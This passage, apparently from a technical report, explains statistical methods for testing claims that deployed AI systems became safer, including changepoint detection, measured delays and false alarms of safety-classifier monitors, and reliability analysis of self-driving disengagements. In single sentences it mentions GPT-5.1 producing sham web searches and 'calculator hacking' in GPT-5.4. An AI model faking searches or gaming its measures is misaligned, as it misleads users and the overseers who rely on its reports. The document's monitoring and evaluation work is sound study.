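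When an update brings a real improvement, the company can add a second fixed line at the lower rate, so that later versions also have to preserve the gain. It should keep the original line on the chart.

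## Changepoint methods for dating a change

A control chart can signal that the harm rate has changed, but a claim that an update made a system safer also depends on when the rate changed. If the rate fell two weeks before the release, the release did not cause the fall. Changepoint methods estimate when the process generating the data changed.

Retrospective methods analyze a finished record, such as a year of weekly counts, and find the dates that best divide it into distinct periods. Online methods update with each new count and raise an alarm when the evidence for a change is strong enough. Retrospective methods usually date a change more accurately because they use the data on both sides of it. Online methods have to flag a change soon after it happens, when little later data is available, and their alarms nearly always come later than the change.

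| Method | What it assumes | What it produces | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with a penalty (retrospective) | The rate is constant between changes | The best-fitting dates | Nothing by itself; a larger penalty gives fewer dates |
| Test for one change at an unknown date (retrospective) | At most one change, many independent observations | A verdict on whether the rate changed | The risk of a false positive in this record |
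| Bayesian changepoint detection (online) | How often changes occur and how large they tend to be | A probability for each possible date of the latest change | No false-alarm rate, unless the analyst sets one by simulation |
| Shiryaev–Roberts statistic (online) | A known old rate and a guess at the new one | A running measure of evidence | The average time to a false alarm |
| E-detector (online) | Only a limit on the old behaviour, such as "at least 20 a week" | A running measure of evidence | The average time to a false alarm |

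### Dividing a finished record

Suppose reviewers grade the same number of messages every week. In the first six weeks they find 22, 18, 21, 17, 23 and 19 harmful outputs, an average of 20. In the next six they find 15, 12, 16, 13, 11 and 17, an average of 14.

Segmentation splits the record into stretches and gives each stretch a cost that measures how badly a constant rate fits it. It then chooses the dates that minimise

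total cost = sum of the segments' costs + penalty for the number of changepoints

Without the penalty, the best fit would put nearly every week in its own segment. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which uses the method to find turning points in language model training, describes a measure of misfit based on squared deviations from each segment's average. For counts of rare harms, a natural measure is minus twice the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the counts at the segment's average rate.

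Splitting the record in two then lowers the cost by

gain = 2 × [S₁ × ln(m₁ ÷ m) + S₂ × ln(m₂ ÷ m)]

where S₁ and S₂ are the total counts before and after the split, m₁ and m₂ are the weekly averages, and m is the average of the whole record. For a split after week 6, the gain is 2 × [120 × ln(20 ÷ 17) + 84 × ln(14 ÷ 17)], or 6.4.

| Split after week | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
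| Gain | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The best date is after week 6, but whether the method reports it depends on the penalty. It reports a change with a common choice of penalty, 2 × ln(12), or 5.0, but not with a penalty of 10. The smaller penalty would also find a change in more than one in ten records of this length where nothing had changed. An analyst who reports a date from segmentation should fix the penalty before seeing the data and report it with the date.

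### A date named in advance and a date found by searching

If the company named the end of week 6 as its release date before collecting the data, the gain of 6.4 passes the usual 5 percent threshold of 3.84. Chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 1.2 percent of the time.

If the analyst found the date by trying every week, the threshold must be higher, because each date tried is another chance of a false positive. The analyst should compare the largest test result with the largest that would be expected if nothing had changed, as the documentation of the statistics package Stata explains. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, simulated the thresholds for this comparison. For a change in one quantity, with the first and last 15 percent of the record left out, they are 8.68 at the 5 percent level and 7.12 at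 the 10 percent level. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated them without simulation and got 8.86 and 7.30, so a gain of 6.4 is below all four thresholds.

These thresholds apply to long records, though, and this one has only twelve points. Excluding 15 percent at each end leaves nine possible dates, so there are fewer chances of a false positive than in the long records the tables cover. A normal approximation for nine dates gives a 5 percent threshold of roughly 7. The searched date, with a gain of 6.4, still narrowly fails the test, because chance alone would produce a gain that large about 6 percent of the time.

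Both calculations also assume that weekly counts vary only through sampling error. If their variance is twice what sampling error alone would produce, the analyst should halve the gain to 3.2, which is not significant even for a date named in advance. O'Reilly and Whelan show in *Testing Parameter Stability* that these tests also report false breaks too often when bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks or when the variance is unequal, and propose simulating thresholds that suit the data.

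Comparing the rates before and after the named date still does not establish a 20 percent improvement. The later rate is 70 percent of the earlier one, with a 90 percent interval from 55 to 88 percent. A 20 percent improvement would put the later rate at 80 percent of the earlier one, which is inside that interval, so the claim is unresolved.

The date is also uncertain, since splits after weeks 5 and 7 fit almost as well as the best one. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point* (2018) points out that how well the usual method dates a break in a limited record depends on the size of the shift, and that many shifts that matter in practice are small compared with the ordinary variation. Standard confidence intervals for the date also tend to be too narrow when the shift is moderate.

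### Raising an alarm as the counts arrive

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic applies the gambler's bets from sequential testing to a change at an unknown time. Every week a new gambler arrives with $1 and bets that the rate has just fallen from 20 to 14. A week with x harmful outputs multiplies each gambler's money by L = e⁶ × 0.7ˣ, which averages 1 if the rate is still 20. The statistic R is the gamblers' total wealth:

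new R = L × (old R + 1)

The CUSUM can take a similar form, which tracks only the richest gambler. In the table, both start at zero in week 1.

| Week | Harmful outputs | Multiplier L | Shiryaev–Roberts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 15 | 1.92 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 5.58 | 22 | 11 |
| 9 | 16 | 1.34 | 31 | 14 |
| 10 | 13 | 3.91 | 127 | 56 |
| 11 | 11 | 7.98 | 1,019 | 447 |

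With a threshold of 104, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic raises an alarm in week 10 and the CUSUM in week 11. The richest gambler started in week 7, so that is the week to look up in the release log, rather than the week of either alarm.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalised both statistics. An e-detector is a non-negative running measure M that satisfies, as long as nothing has changed,

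average of M when the analyst stops ≤ average number of observations by then

for every stopping rule. In the gambling picture, the gamblers together cannot expect to hold more than the dollars they brought. If the analyst stops when M reaches 104, M is at least 104 at that moment, so the average wait for a false alarm must be at least 104 weeks. The guarantee needs neither independent observations nor a fixed old rate. In the example it also holds if the expected count varies from week to week, provided that it never falls below 20 and that each week's count otherwise varies only by chance. As with e-processes, the analyst can average several e-detectors that bet on different new rates.

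An average of 104 weeks before a false alarm is a weaker guarantee than a 5 percent limit on the risk of one. The inequality allows up to a 12 percent chance of a false alarm in the first 12 weeks and up to 50 percent in the first year. Shin and colleagues show how to instead limit the risk of ever raising a false alarm, by giving the gamblers starting sums that add up to at most $1. Gamblers who arrive late then have little money, so the method takes longer to detect a late change.

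The online method raised an alarm in week 10, although the searched-date test found the same fall inconclusive. The results differ because the online method took the old rate of 20 as known. If the true rate had been 17 all along, the average multiplier would be about 2.5 instead of 1, and a false alarm would soon follow. The guarantee also fails when there is extra variation. With a true average of 20 but twice the expected variance, the average multiplier is about 2.1.

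Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, to detect when its average points margin improved from −1 or worse to above 1. They set the threshold to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team. The method used only the scores, and the researchers supplied his return as the explanation.

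Bayesian online changepoint detection calculates a probability for each possible run length, the number of weeks since the last change. Each week the run either grows by one or starts again. Suppose that, before seeing the data, the analyst expects a change about once in 50 weeks and a new rate each time of about 20, give or take 10. After week 12, the probability that the rate has changed is only about 28 percent. If it changed once, the probability that the change came after week 5, 6 or 7 is about 66 percent. An analyst who expected a change every ten weeks would put the probability of a change well above 50 percent. These probabilities are easy to understand, but a company that wants to announce an improvement can raise them by assuming that changes are common.

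### The case for monitoring language models this way

Xie argues that changepoint detection should become a central tool for deployed language models. The proposal begins with a score Z for each completed interaction, such as a measure of safety or of agreement with later feedback. An alarm sounds at the first time t when a statistic W, calculated from all the scores so far, exceeds a threshold b:

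alarm time = first t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

The analyst chooses b to limit false alarms. Xie would look for changes in how each score depends on what came before. After an alarm, the company may have to suspend its accuracy guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions.

Xie's article is a short discussion without experiments, so it gives reasons to use these methods but no evidence of how well they work. Like the audit by Richter and colleagues, it deals with any change in behaviour, so an alarm alone would not show that a model had improved.

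Leong provides some of the missing measurements for safety classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered or harmful ones. The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference from the start of the stream.

| Classifier | Average delay, easiest to hardest shift (prompts) | Unchanged streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 24 to 37 | 9.5% |
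| Text-Moderation | 25 to 35 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28 to 94 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 28 to 86 | 8.0% |

Every shifted stream eventually raised an alarm. The errors were false alarms, either before the shift or in the unchanged comparison stream. A service that handled a million prompts a day in unchanged streams of 500, the length tested, would get about 40 to 190 false alarms daily. On more varied traffic, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent, but recalibrating on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6 percent.

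The delays would probably be longer in real use, because the streams mostly switched from entirely harmless prompts to harmful ones, a far larger change than a company would normally see. When the shift came in gradually over 200 prompts, the average delay for DeBERTa rose to 210 prompts and the monitor missed one stream in ten. In a simulation, a CUSUM took about 930 prompts to detect a shift that affected only 4 percent of prompts, while the original monitor needed a shift of 20 percent. But the CUSUM's false-alarm rate was about 100 percent in one run with mixed traffic and about 7 percent in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. The experiments also measured changes in scores, so they do not show how quickly a monitor would detect a drop in a classifier's accuracy.

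### From a date to a cause

To explain a change, the analyst needs a dated log of everything that could have affected the measured rate: model releases, edits to the system prompt, new filters, changes to the grader, and outside events such as school holidays or a widely shared attack. Someone should record these events as they happen, because people who write the log afterwards will tend to include whatever fits the change.

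A match between the estimated date and one entry is weak evidence if the log is long. Suppose it has ten entries scattered at random over a year, and the change could have occurred in any of five weeks. At least one entry will fall in those weeks about 64 percent of the time.

Outsiders rarely have such a log, but they can build part of one for models available through an API. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a very short prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and looked for lasting shifts. In tests on models they altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training. On live services, it found about 2.2 changes per endpoint a year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at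 Chutes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days.

A customer's year of harm counts may therefore span unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues' method cannot distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new hardware, and many of the changes it detects may have no effect on harm.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents an e-detector that also suggests what changed. A language model reads past texts, proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers may have shifted, and bets on the answers for the next text. The detector compares each new text with a sample from before the change. Its limit on false alarms becomes exact only as that sample grows, but 30 texts were enough in experiments.

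The researchers tested it on an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known update. The questions showed that doctors less often had to restructure drafts or remove redundant content after the update, and many rheumatologists also said the notes had improved. However, a monitor that used numerical summaries of the texts detected the update sooner than the one that asked questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may pick out something that changed at the same time as the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret the result.

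### Control categories and false release dates

A harm category that the update should not affect helps separate the update's effect from other influences. Suppose the update targeted self-harm advice, where weekly counts fell from 20 to 14, a drop of 30 percent. Over the same weeks, counts for malware, which the update did not target, fell from 40 to 34, a drop of 15 percent. If the same outside influence acted on both categories, the update left self-harm counts at 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or 82 percent, of their expected level without it. The estimated reduction due to the update is then 18 percent instead of 30, with a 95 percent interval from a 41 percent fall to a 15 percent rise.

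The comparison is misleading if news events or attackers affect only the control category, or if the update affects it too. Using several control categories, named in advance, is more reliable than using one.

Comparing the real release date with false ones, on which nothing changed, requires a long record. If each comparison uses six weeks of data on either side of the date, a year has room for only four that do not overlap. Even if the real release had no effect, it would have a 25 percent chance of showing the largest fall of the four.

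### Several changes in one week

If a new model and a new filter arrive in the same week, a weekly record can measure only their combined effect. A 30 percent fall in harm could mean that the model became 30 percent safer and the filter did nothing, or that the model became 10 percent worse and the filter blocked 36 percent of the resulting harm, since 1.10 × 0.64 is about 0.70. More weeks of data would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise but could not separate the model's effect from the filter's.

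A holdback that keeps the whole old system running has the same limitation. To separate the effects of the model and the filter, the company has to either run random groups on all four combinations of old and new model with old and new filter, or release the two changes several weeks apart. A new grader is easier to handle because the company can regrade stored outputs from both periods.

### When a gradual improvement looks like a step

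Most simple changepoint methods assume that the rate is constant between changes, so they report a step even when the decline is steady. Suppose the expected count starts at 200 a week and falls by 2 every week for 24 weeks. The average is 189 in the first half and 165 in the second, so the best single split falls in the middle, with a gain of about 19.5. That is far above the threshold for a searched date, even though nothing special happened that week. A company that released an update that week could claim credit for a 13 percent improvement that was already under way. A straight line fits these counts better, with a gain of about 26, so the analyst should compare a step with a steady trend before naming a date.

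An interrupted time series estimates the trend and the step together, using a date fixed in advance:

expected count = a + b × week + c × (0 before the release, 1 after it)

Here b is the trend and c is the step. In the steady decline, b would be −2 and c would be zero. Analysts often add a term that lets the slope change after the release, because a staged rollout or users' gradual adaptation produces a bend rather than a step.

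Allowing for a trend takes much more data. In the twelve-week example, the counts show no trend within either half, so the estimated step is still a fall of 6 in the weekly count. But its standard error doubles from 2.4 to 4.8, and the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 15 to a rise of about 3. Twelve weeks of data are too few to distinguish a sudden improvement at the release from a gradual one that began earlier.

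## Failure trends, rare severe events and forecasts

A developer who corrects faults all year may expect harm to fall gradually rather than in one step. Engineers use the term "reliability growth" for a fall in the failure rate as people find and correct faults. It is the engineering idea closest to the claim that AI becomes safer in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies it to AI by treating retraining, a revised policy or a tighter control as a repair.

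### Testing a run of failures for a trend

The Laplace test uses only the times at which failures occurred. If the failure rate is constant, the failures scatter evenly over the period and their average time is close to the midpoint. If the system is improving, more of them come early. For n failures in a period of length T, the test statistic is

U = (average failure time − T ÷ 2) ÷ (T ÷ √(12n))

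If the rate is constant, U is approximately normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value below −1.645 is therefore evidence of improvement at the 5 percent level.

Suppose a chatbot had 20 serious failures in 12 months, at 0.3, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.5, 3.9, 4.3, 4.8, 5.3, 5.9, 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9.0, 10.2 and 11.5 months. The average failure time is 4.7 months, so U = (4.7 − 6) ÷ (12 ÷ √240), or −1.68. If the failure rate were constant, a value this low would occur about 4.7 percent of the time, which is just under the usual 5 percent threshold.

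But calendar time is often the wrong measure. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest measuring time in use instead, such as calls to an algorithm or miles driven. The table applies the test to the same 20 failures with three measures of time. In both traffic examples, the chatbot handles 18 million conversations over the year.

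| Clock | Average position of the failures | Midpoint | U | One-sided p | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 4.7 months | 6 months | −1.68 | 0.047 | 0.80 |
| Conversations, if traffic halves after June | 8.6 million | 9 million | −0.37 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Conversations, if traffic doubles after June | 5.5 million | 9 million | −2.98 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

If traffic halved, there were 14 failures in the first 12 million conversations and 6 in the last 6 million. The rate barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.0 per million, and the number of failures fell mainly because people used the chatbot less. If traffic doubled, the rate fell from 2.3 to 0.5 per million. That is a 79% drop, compared with a 57% drop in the number of failures.

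The test also assumes that failures are independent. If ten incidents had each caused two of the 20 failures at almost the same time, counting incidents instead of failures would give a U of −1.19 on the calendar clock and a p-value of 0.12.

The last column of the table comes from the power-law model, which also estimates how fast a system is improving:

expected failures by time t = a × t^b

The failure rate falls if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1 and rises if b is above 1. Each time total use doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^(b − 1). With b at 0.8, every doubling cuts the rate by 13 percent, so halving the rate takes 32 times as much use. The standard estimate of b is n divided by the sum of ln(T ÷ tᵢ), where tᵢ is the time of the i-th failure.

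On the calendar clock, the 90 percent interval for b is 0.53 to 1.11. This includes 1, so the model does not rule out a constant rate, although the Laplace test did. The two tests are sensitive to different shapes of decline, and an analyst who tries both has two chances of a false positive, so the plan should specify which one to use.

The model can also be used to test for a minimum improvement. Suppose the claim is that the second half of the year's use produced at least 20 percent fewer failures than the first half. The expected ratio between the halves is 2^b − 1, so the claim requires b to be 0.85 or less. Even if traffic doubled, the 90 percent interval for b runs from 0.42 to 0.88. Twenty failures are therefore enough to show that this system improved, but they leave the 20 percent claim unresolved because the interval includes values above 0.85.

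### California's self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide some of the few public records long enough for this kind of analysis. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every disengagement, which happens when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the safety driver has to take over.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed disengagement reports from four self-driving car companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled disengagements per mile as a curve over time and allowed for the changing mileage of each car. They tried three curves from software engineering (Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a spline, which is flexible enough to follow irregular changes. They found improvement at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but not at Zoox.

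Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data using monthly totals. The last column of the table gives the 95 percent intervals that follow from their estimates.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end | Monthly change in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.2 to 0.05 | −9.1% to −4.7% |
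| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 10 to 0.1 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.6 throughout | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would produce. Once Pan and colleagues widened the uncertainty range to account for this variation, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from zero. They recommend that Waymo keep monitoring rather than report progress.

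Their monthly totals don't account for differences between individual cars, but Hong and colleagues tested for such differences and found almost none. The spline also fitted Waymo's data clearly better than the three smooth curves, which suggests that the rate rose and fell over time. Both findings favour the more cautious reading. There is also reason for caution about Pony AI's hundredfold improvement, because every disengagement in its first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

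Even if disengagements certainly fell, the cars might not have become safer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers take over when there is no danger, and some dangers pass by luck without anyone noticing. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and pay less attention.

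Suppose dangerous situations fall from 100 to 80 a year, while the share that the car or driver catches drops from 90 to 60 percent. Recorded disengagements fall from 90 to 48, which looks like a 47 percent improvement, but the number of dangerous situations that neither catches rises from 10 to 32. A company can also lower its disengagement count by discouraging drivers from taking over. Chatbot developers face the same problem if they measure safety by how often staff override an AI agent.

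### Why a falling trend is not enough

Zhao and colleagues accept growth models for planning. Their earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, compared the forecasts with what happened, and used past errors to correct later forecasts. A company can use such forecasts to decide how much testing to schedule.

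They object to using the forecasts to decide whether a system is safe enough. A downward trend in failures across many updates does not mean every update was an improvement. People are exposed to the latest version, while the trend is based on the failures of earlier ones. If the latest update made the system much worse, the forecast will not change until failures start to occur.

Suppose nine updates each cut a failure rate by about 10 percent, and the trend predicts 1 failure per million conversations for the tenth, but that version fails 5 times per million. Its first 139,000 conversations still have an even chance of containing no failure, and if they contain none, the record will look better than ever during that time. New versions can also introduce faults that nobody had reason to expect from earlier versions, as happened with the sham web searches that appeared with GPT-5.1.

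Extrapolation also depends on the choice of curve. The Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto curves fitted Waymo's two years of data almost equally well. If the published Gompertz curve continued for two more years, the rate would fall from about 0.06 to 0.01 per 1,000 miles. A Musa–Okumoto curve that fell from 0.1 to 0.06 in the first two years would fall only to about 0.04 in the next two. The Musa–Okumoto curve cannot rise, so an analyst who uses only that model rules out deterioration in advance.

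A forecast can be nearly impossible to check when failures are few. For the chatbot with 20 failures in a year, the power law on the calendar clock predicts about 15 failures in the next year, while a constant rate predicts 20. Even if the power law were right, the count could vary by chance from 8 to 23, so it would probably not show which forecast was better.

Zhao and colleagues say that trend extrapolation could support a safety decision if someone could show that every update makes the system more reliable. They add that nobody has yet found an argument that shows this, and that finding one may be infeasible. A more modest use is to treat the forecast as an initial belief and test it against the new version's own record. That requires a forecasting model whose "99 percent confidence" statements have been right about 99 percent of the time, and few people have checked growth models at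 such high confidence levels.

### Severe harms that have never happened

Trend tests require failures to analyse, but a developer hopes to have none of the most severe kind, such as an AI system helping someone cause mass casualties.

A record with no events can set an upper bound on the event rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in N independent exposures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent gives N ≈ 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10 million, a company needs about 30 million event-free exposures. If even a few events occur, it needs considerably more exposures.

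| Events observed | Exposures needed to show a rate below 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 5 | 105 million |

These numbers hold only if someone would have noticed any event. If the company would learn of only half the events, it needs 60 million exposures. An event-free record is also weak evidence about attackers who have not yet tried.

A period without severe events can show improvement only if there were some in the earlier period. Suppose the old version of a model caused three severe events in 30 million conversations and the new version caused none in another 30 million. If both versions were equally safe, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three events came from the old version. The old version would need to have caused at least five events for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.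 If neither version caused any, the company can claim that the rate is low, but not that it fell.

Updates make it difficult to support even a claim that the rate is low. A product with 100,000 conversations a day needs 300 days to reach 30 million. If its developer releases a new version every six weeks, each version handles at most 4.2 million conversations, which supports only an upper bound of about 7 in 10 million. Pooling the data from seven versions can put a lower upper bound on their average rate, but one version, possibly the one now in use, could still be far worse than the others.

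Pan and colleagues treat evidence as out of date once the model, its document collection or its tools change. They want developers to record every change to the system and retest the parts it affects. A system that modifies itself should meet the same standard. Its developers should log each lasting change as a new version and compare failures before and after it.

### Adding what was known beforehand

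Evaluators would not need thirty million conversations if they already had good reason to think a system safe. Bayesian inference combines such reasons with the record. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the data arrive. When the record contains no events, the conclusion depends heavily on that distribution, and nobody can justify all its details.

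Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is no more than 1 in a billion". The method then considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give, so the result is deliberately pessimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the distribution behind this result need not be what the assessor believes.

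Write θ for the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p for the limit the assessor wants to establish. After N exposures without an event, Zhao and colleagues' result is

lowest confidence = θ(1 − ε)^N ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N]

This formula uses the worst case whether or not the system meets the target ε. If the system meets it, the formula sets the failure rate at exactly ε, where a good system is least likely to have a clean record. If the system misses it, the formula sets the rate just above p, where a clean record is most likely for an unacceptable system.

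Zhao and colleagues asked how far a self-driving car must drive without a fatal accident to show that it is as safe as human drivers, whose rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their target was a car 100 times safer. The right-hand column applies the formula to a chatbot with a limit of 1 failure in 10 million conversations and a target of 1 in a billion.

| Initial confidence that the system meets the target | Fatality-free miles for the car | Event-free conversations for the chatbot |
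|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 7.5 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 30 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 52 million |
| Standard test, with no initial belief | 275 million | 30 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the amount of failure-free use required to about a quarter, and weak prior evidence raises it. No amount of failure-free use can support a limit stricter than the target, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower failure rates.

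Conservative Bayesian inference also requires far more miles than the standard test once failures occur. To show that self-driving cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the standard test requires about 5 billion miles. Conservative Bayesian inference requires about 79 billion, even with 90 percent initial confidence.

The argument depends on the reasons for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system that does not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, could justify high initial confidence because engineers can verify it by conventional means. An AI agent might have an equivalent, such as a payment tool that cannot send more than $100. A filter that is itself a language model is much harder to verify. It would be hard to justify 90 percent confidence that a general chatbot causes a particular severe harm less than once in a billion conversations,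 and without that confidence most of the reduction in required testing disappears.

### Carrying evidence across an update

If a car is updated after completing the required 69 million fatality-free miles, the assessor must decide how much of that record still counts for the new version. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a further belief, φ, which is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

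| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles for the car | Further event-free conversations for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 2 million |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 19 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old version's whole driving record counts toward the new one. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the new version must still be driven more than a quarter as far as the old one was. Even at 80 percent confidence, it must be driven farther than the old one was.

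The reason is that the assessor started with 90 percent confidence that the old version met its safety target, but stated no such confidence in the new one. The assessor can link the new version to the target only through the belief that it is no worse than the old version. If the assessor can justify the same 90 percent confidence in the new version directly, starting again would take only 69 million miles.

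More evidence about the old version can even weaken the case that the new one is safe. If the old version's record becomes extremely good, the worst-case analysis puts more weight on the possibility that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not. A developer therefore cannot make up for doubts about an update with a longer record from the old version.

Replaying old conversations with both versions is one way to gain confidence that the new version is no worse, but this method's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was far too low. Li and colleagues found mixed results across versions, which also gives little reason to start with 99 percent confidence in that.

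*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) extends the method to a system that stays the same while its surroundings change. In the paper's example, a self-driving car moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. Difficult situations fall from 14 to 9 percent of the total, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous. The assessor also starts out 80 percent confident that the car meets its target in each season.

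In this example, 1,000 failure-free situations from the old season replace about 120 from the new one, and the benefit levels off as the old record grows. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is an unchanged model that starts serving a different set of users. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their result does not show how much of the old evidence still applies after a new model release.

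### Releasing in stages

Confidence bootstrapping applies the same kind of reasoning to the pace of a release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini introduced the idea in 2022, and Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe it in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The developer makes a conservative estimate of the chance of completing a limited next stage without a failure, instead of trying to prove a very low failure rate before release. Each stage completed without a failure then justifies a larger one.

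Suppose a developer can justify 90 percent confidence that a severe harm is unlikely enough to ignore for the whole period. Before there is any record of use, the guaranteed chance that the first stage will pass without such a harm is only 90 percent, however large the stage is. After some use without a severe harm, the guaranteed chance for the next stage depends on how large that stage is compared with the record so far.

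| Size of the next stage | Lowest chance that it passes without an event |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the record so far | 99.6% |
| Equal to the record so far | 97.4% |
| Ten times the record so far | 92.7% |

A developer that wants at least a 97 percent chance of a clean next stage can therefore double its total use at each step, but should not increase it tenfold. Smaller steps expose fewer people early, when the evidence is weakest.

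After a significant update, the developer can't simply build on the earlier failure-free stages of deployment, because those stages involved the previous version. The developer has to start again with a small deployment or argue that the new version is no worse.

### Clustered failures and incomplete records

The calculations so far treat each exposure as independent, but failures often come in bursts, for example when a car enters heavy rain or a new method of attack spreads among a chatbot's users. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies what happens when an assessor suspects such clustering. Its model has one probability that any given run fails and another that a run fails when the previous run failed.

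If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing clean record first raises confidence and can then lower it. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is good, but it may also mean that the tests were all easy or that the monitoring does not register failures. The longer the run, the more likely these other explanations become compared with a system that is good but still fails occasionally.

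The problem is less severe for software simple enough to have no faults. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is initially 70 percent confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system is fault-free. As clean tests accumulate, confidence rises towards a ceiling of about θ ÷ (θ + φ₂), where θ is that initial 70 percent and φ₂ is the initial probability that failures cluster. If φ₂ is 10 percent, the ceiling is 87.5 percent, so no number of clean tests will bring confidence to 95 percent. The assessor could reach 95 percent only if φ₂ were below 3.7 percent. Nobody can plausibly call a large language model fault-free, so the less favourable case applies to chatbots.

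In some examples, a few isolated failures followed by a long run without any justify more confidence than a record with no failures. The failures show that the tests can be hard enough to expose a fault and that somebody would record it. A chatbot developer can get similar reassurance, without harming anyone, by mixing known harmful conversations into those the monitoring system reviews and checking whether it flags them.

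Clustering matters even more when several AI agents work together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together. Suppose one agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a second agent checks its work and misses 1 in 1,000 mistakes overall. If their failures were independent, a mistake would go undetected once in a million tasks. If the checker misses half of the first agent's mistakes because both have the same weakness, one goes undetected every 2,000 tasks.

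Records can also omit details that turn out to matter. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the monitor has never failed, a log that does not distinguish between the two supports the same conclusion as one that does.

After a single failure, the evidence needed to regain confidence can depend heavily on whether the log records the type of failure. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Using the same cautious method, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence if the log omits the type, but about 10 trillion if the log records it. Recording the type raises the requirement because the assessor has to allow for the worst combination of the two failure rates. A company that logs only "one failure" could therefore declare its system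 safe again far too early.

A chatbot's filters can fail by blocking a harmless request or by letting a dangerous one through. A failure log should record which of these happened, the version in use and the amount of use. Pan and colleagues found no public collection of real-world failures by AI agents that includes all these details, so outsiders cannot yet fit reliability growth models to such agents as they can to self-driving cars in California.

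## Testing against people who try to break the safeguards

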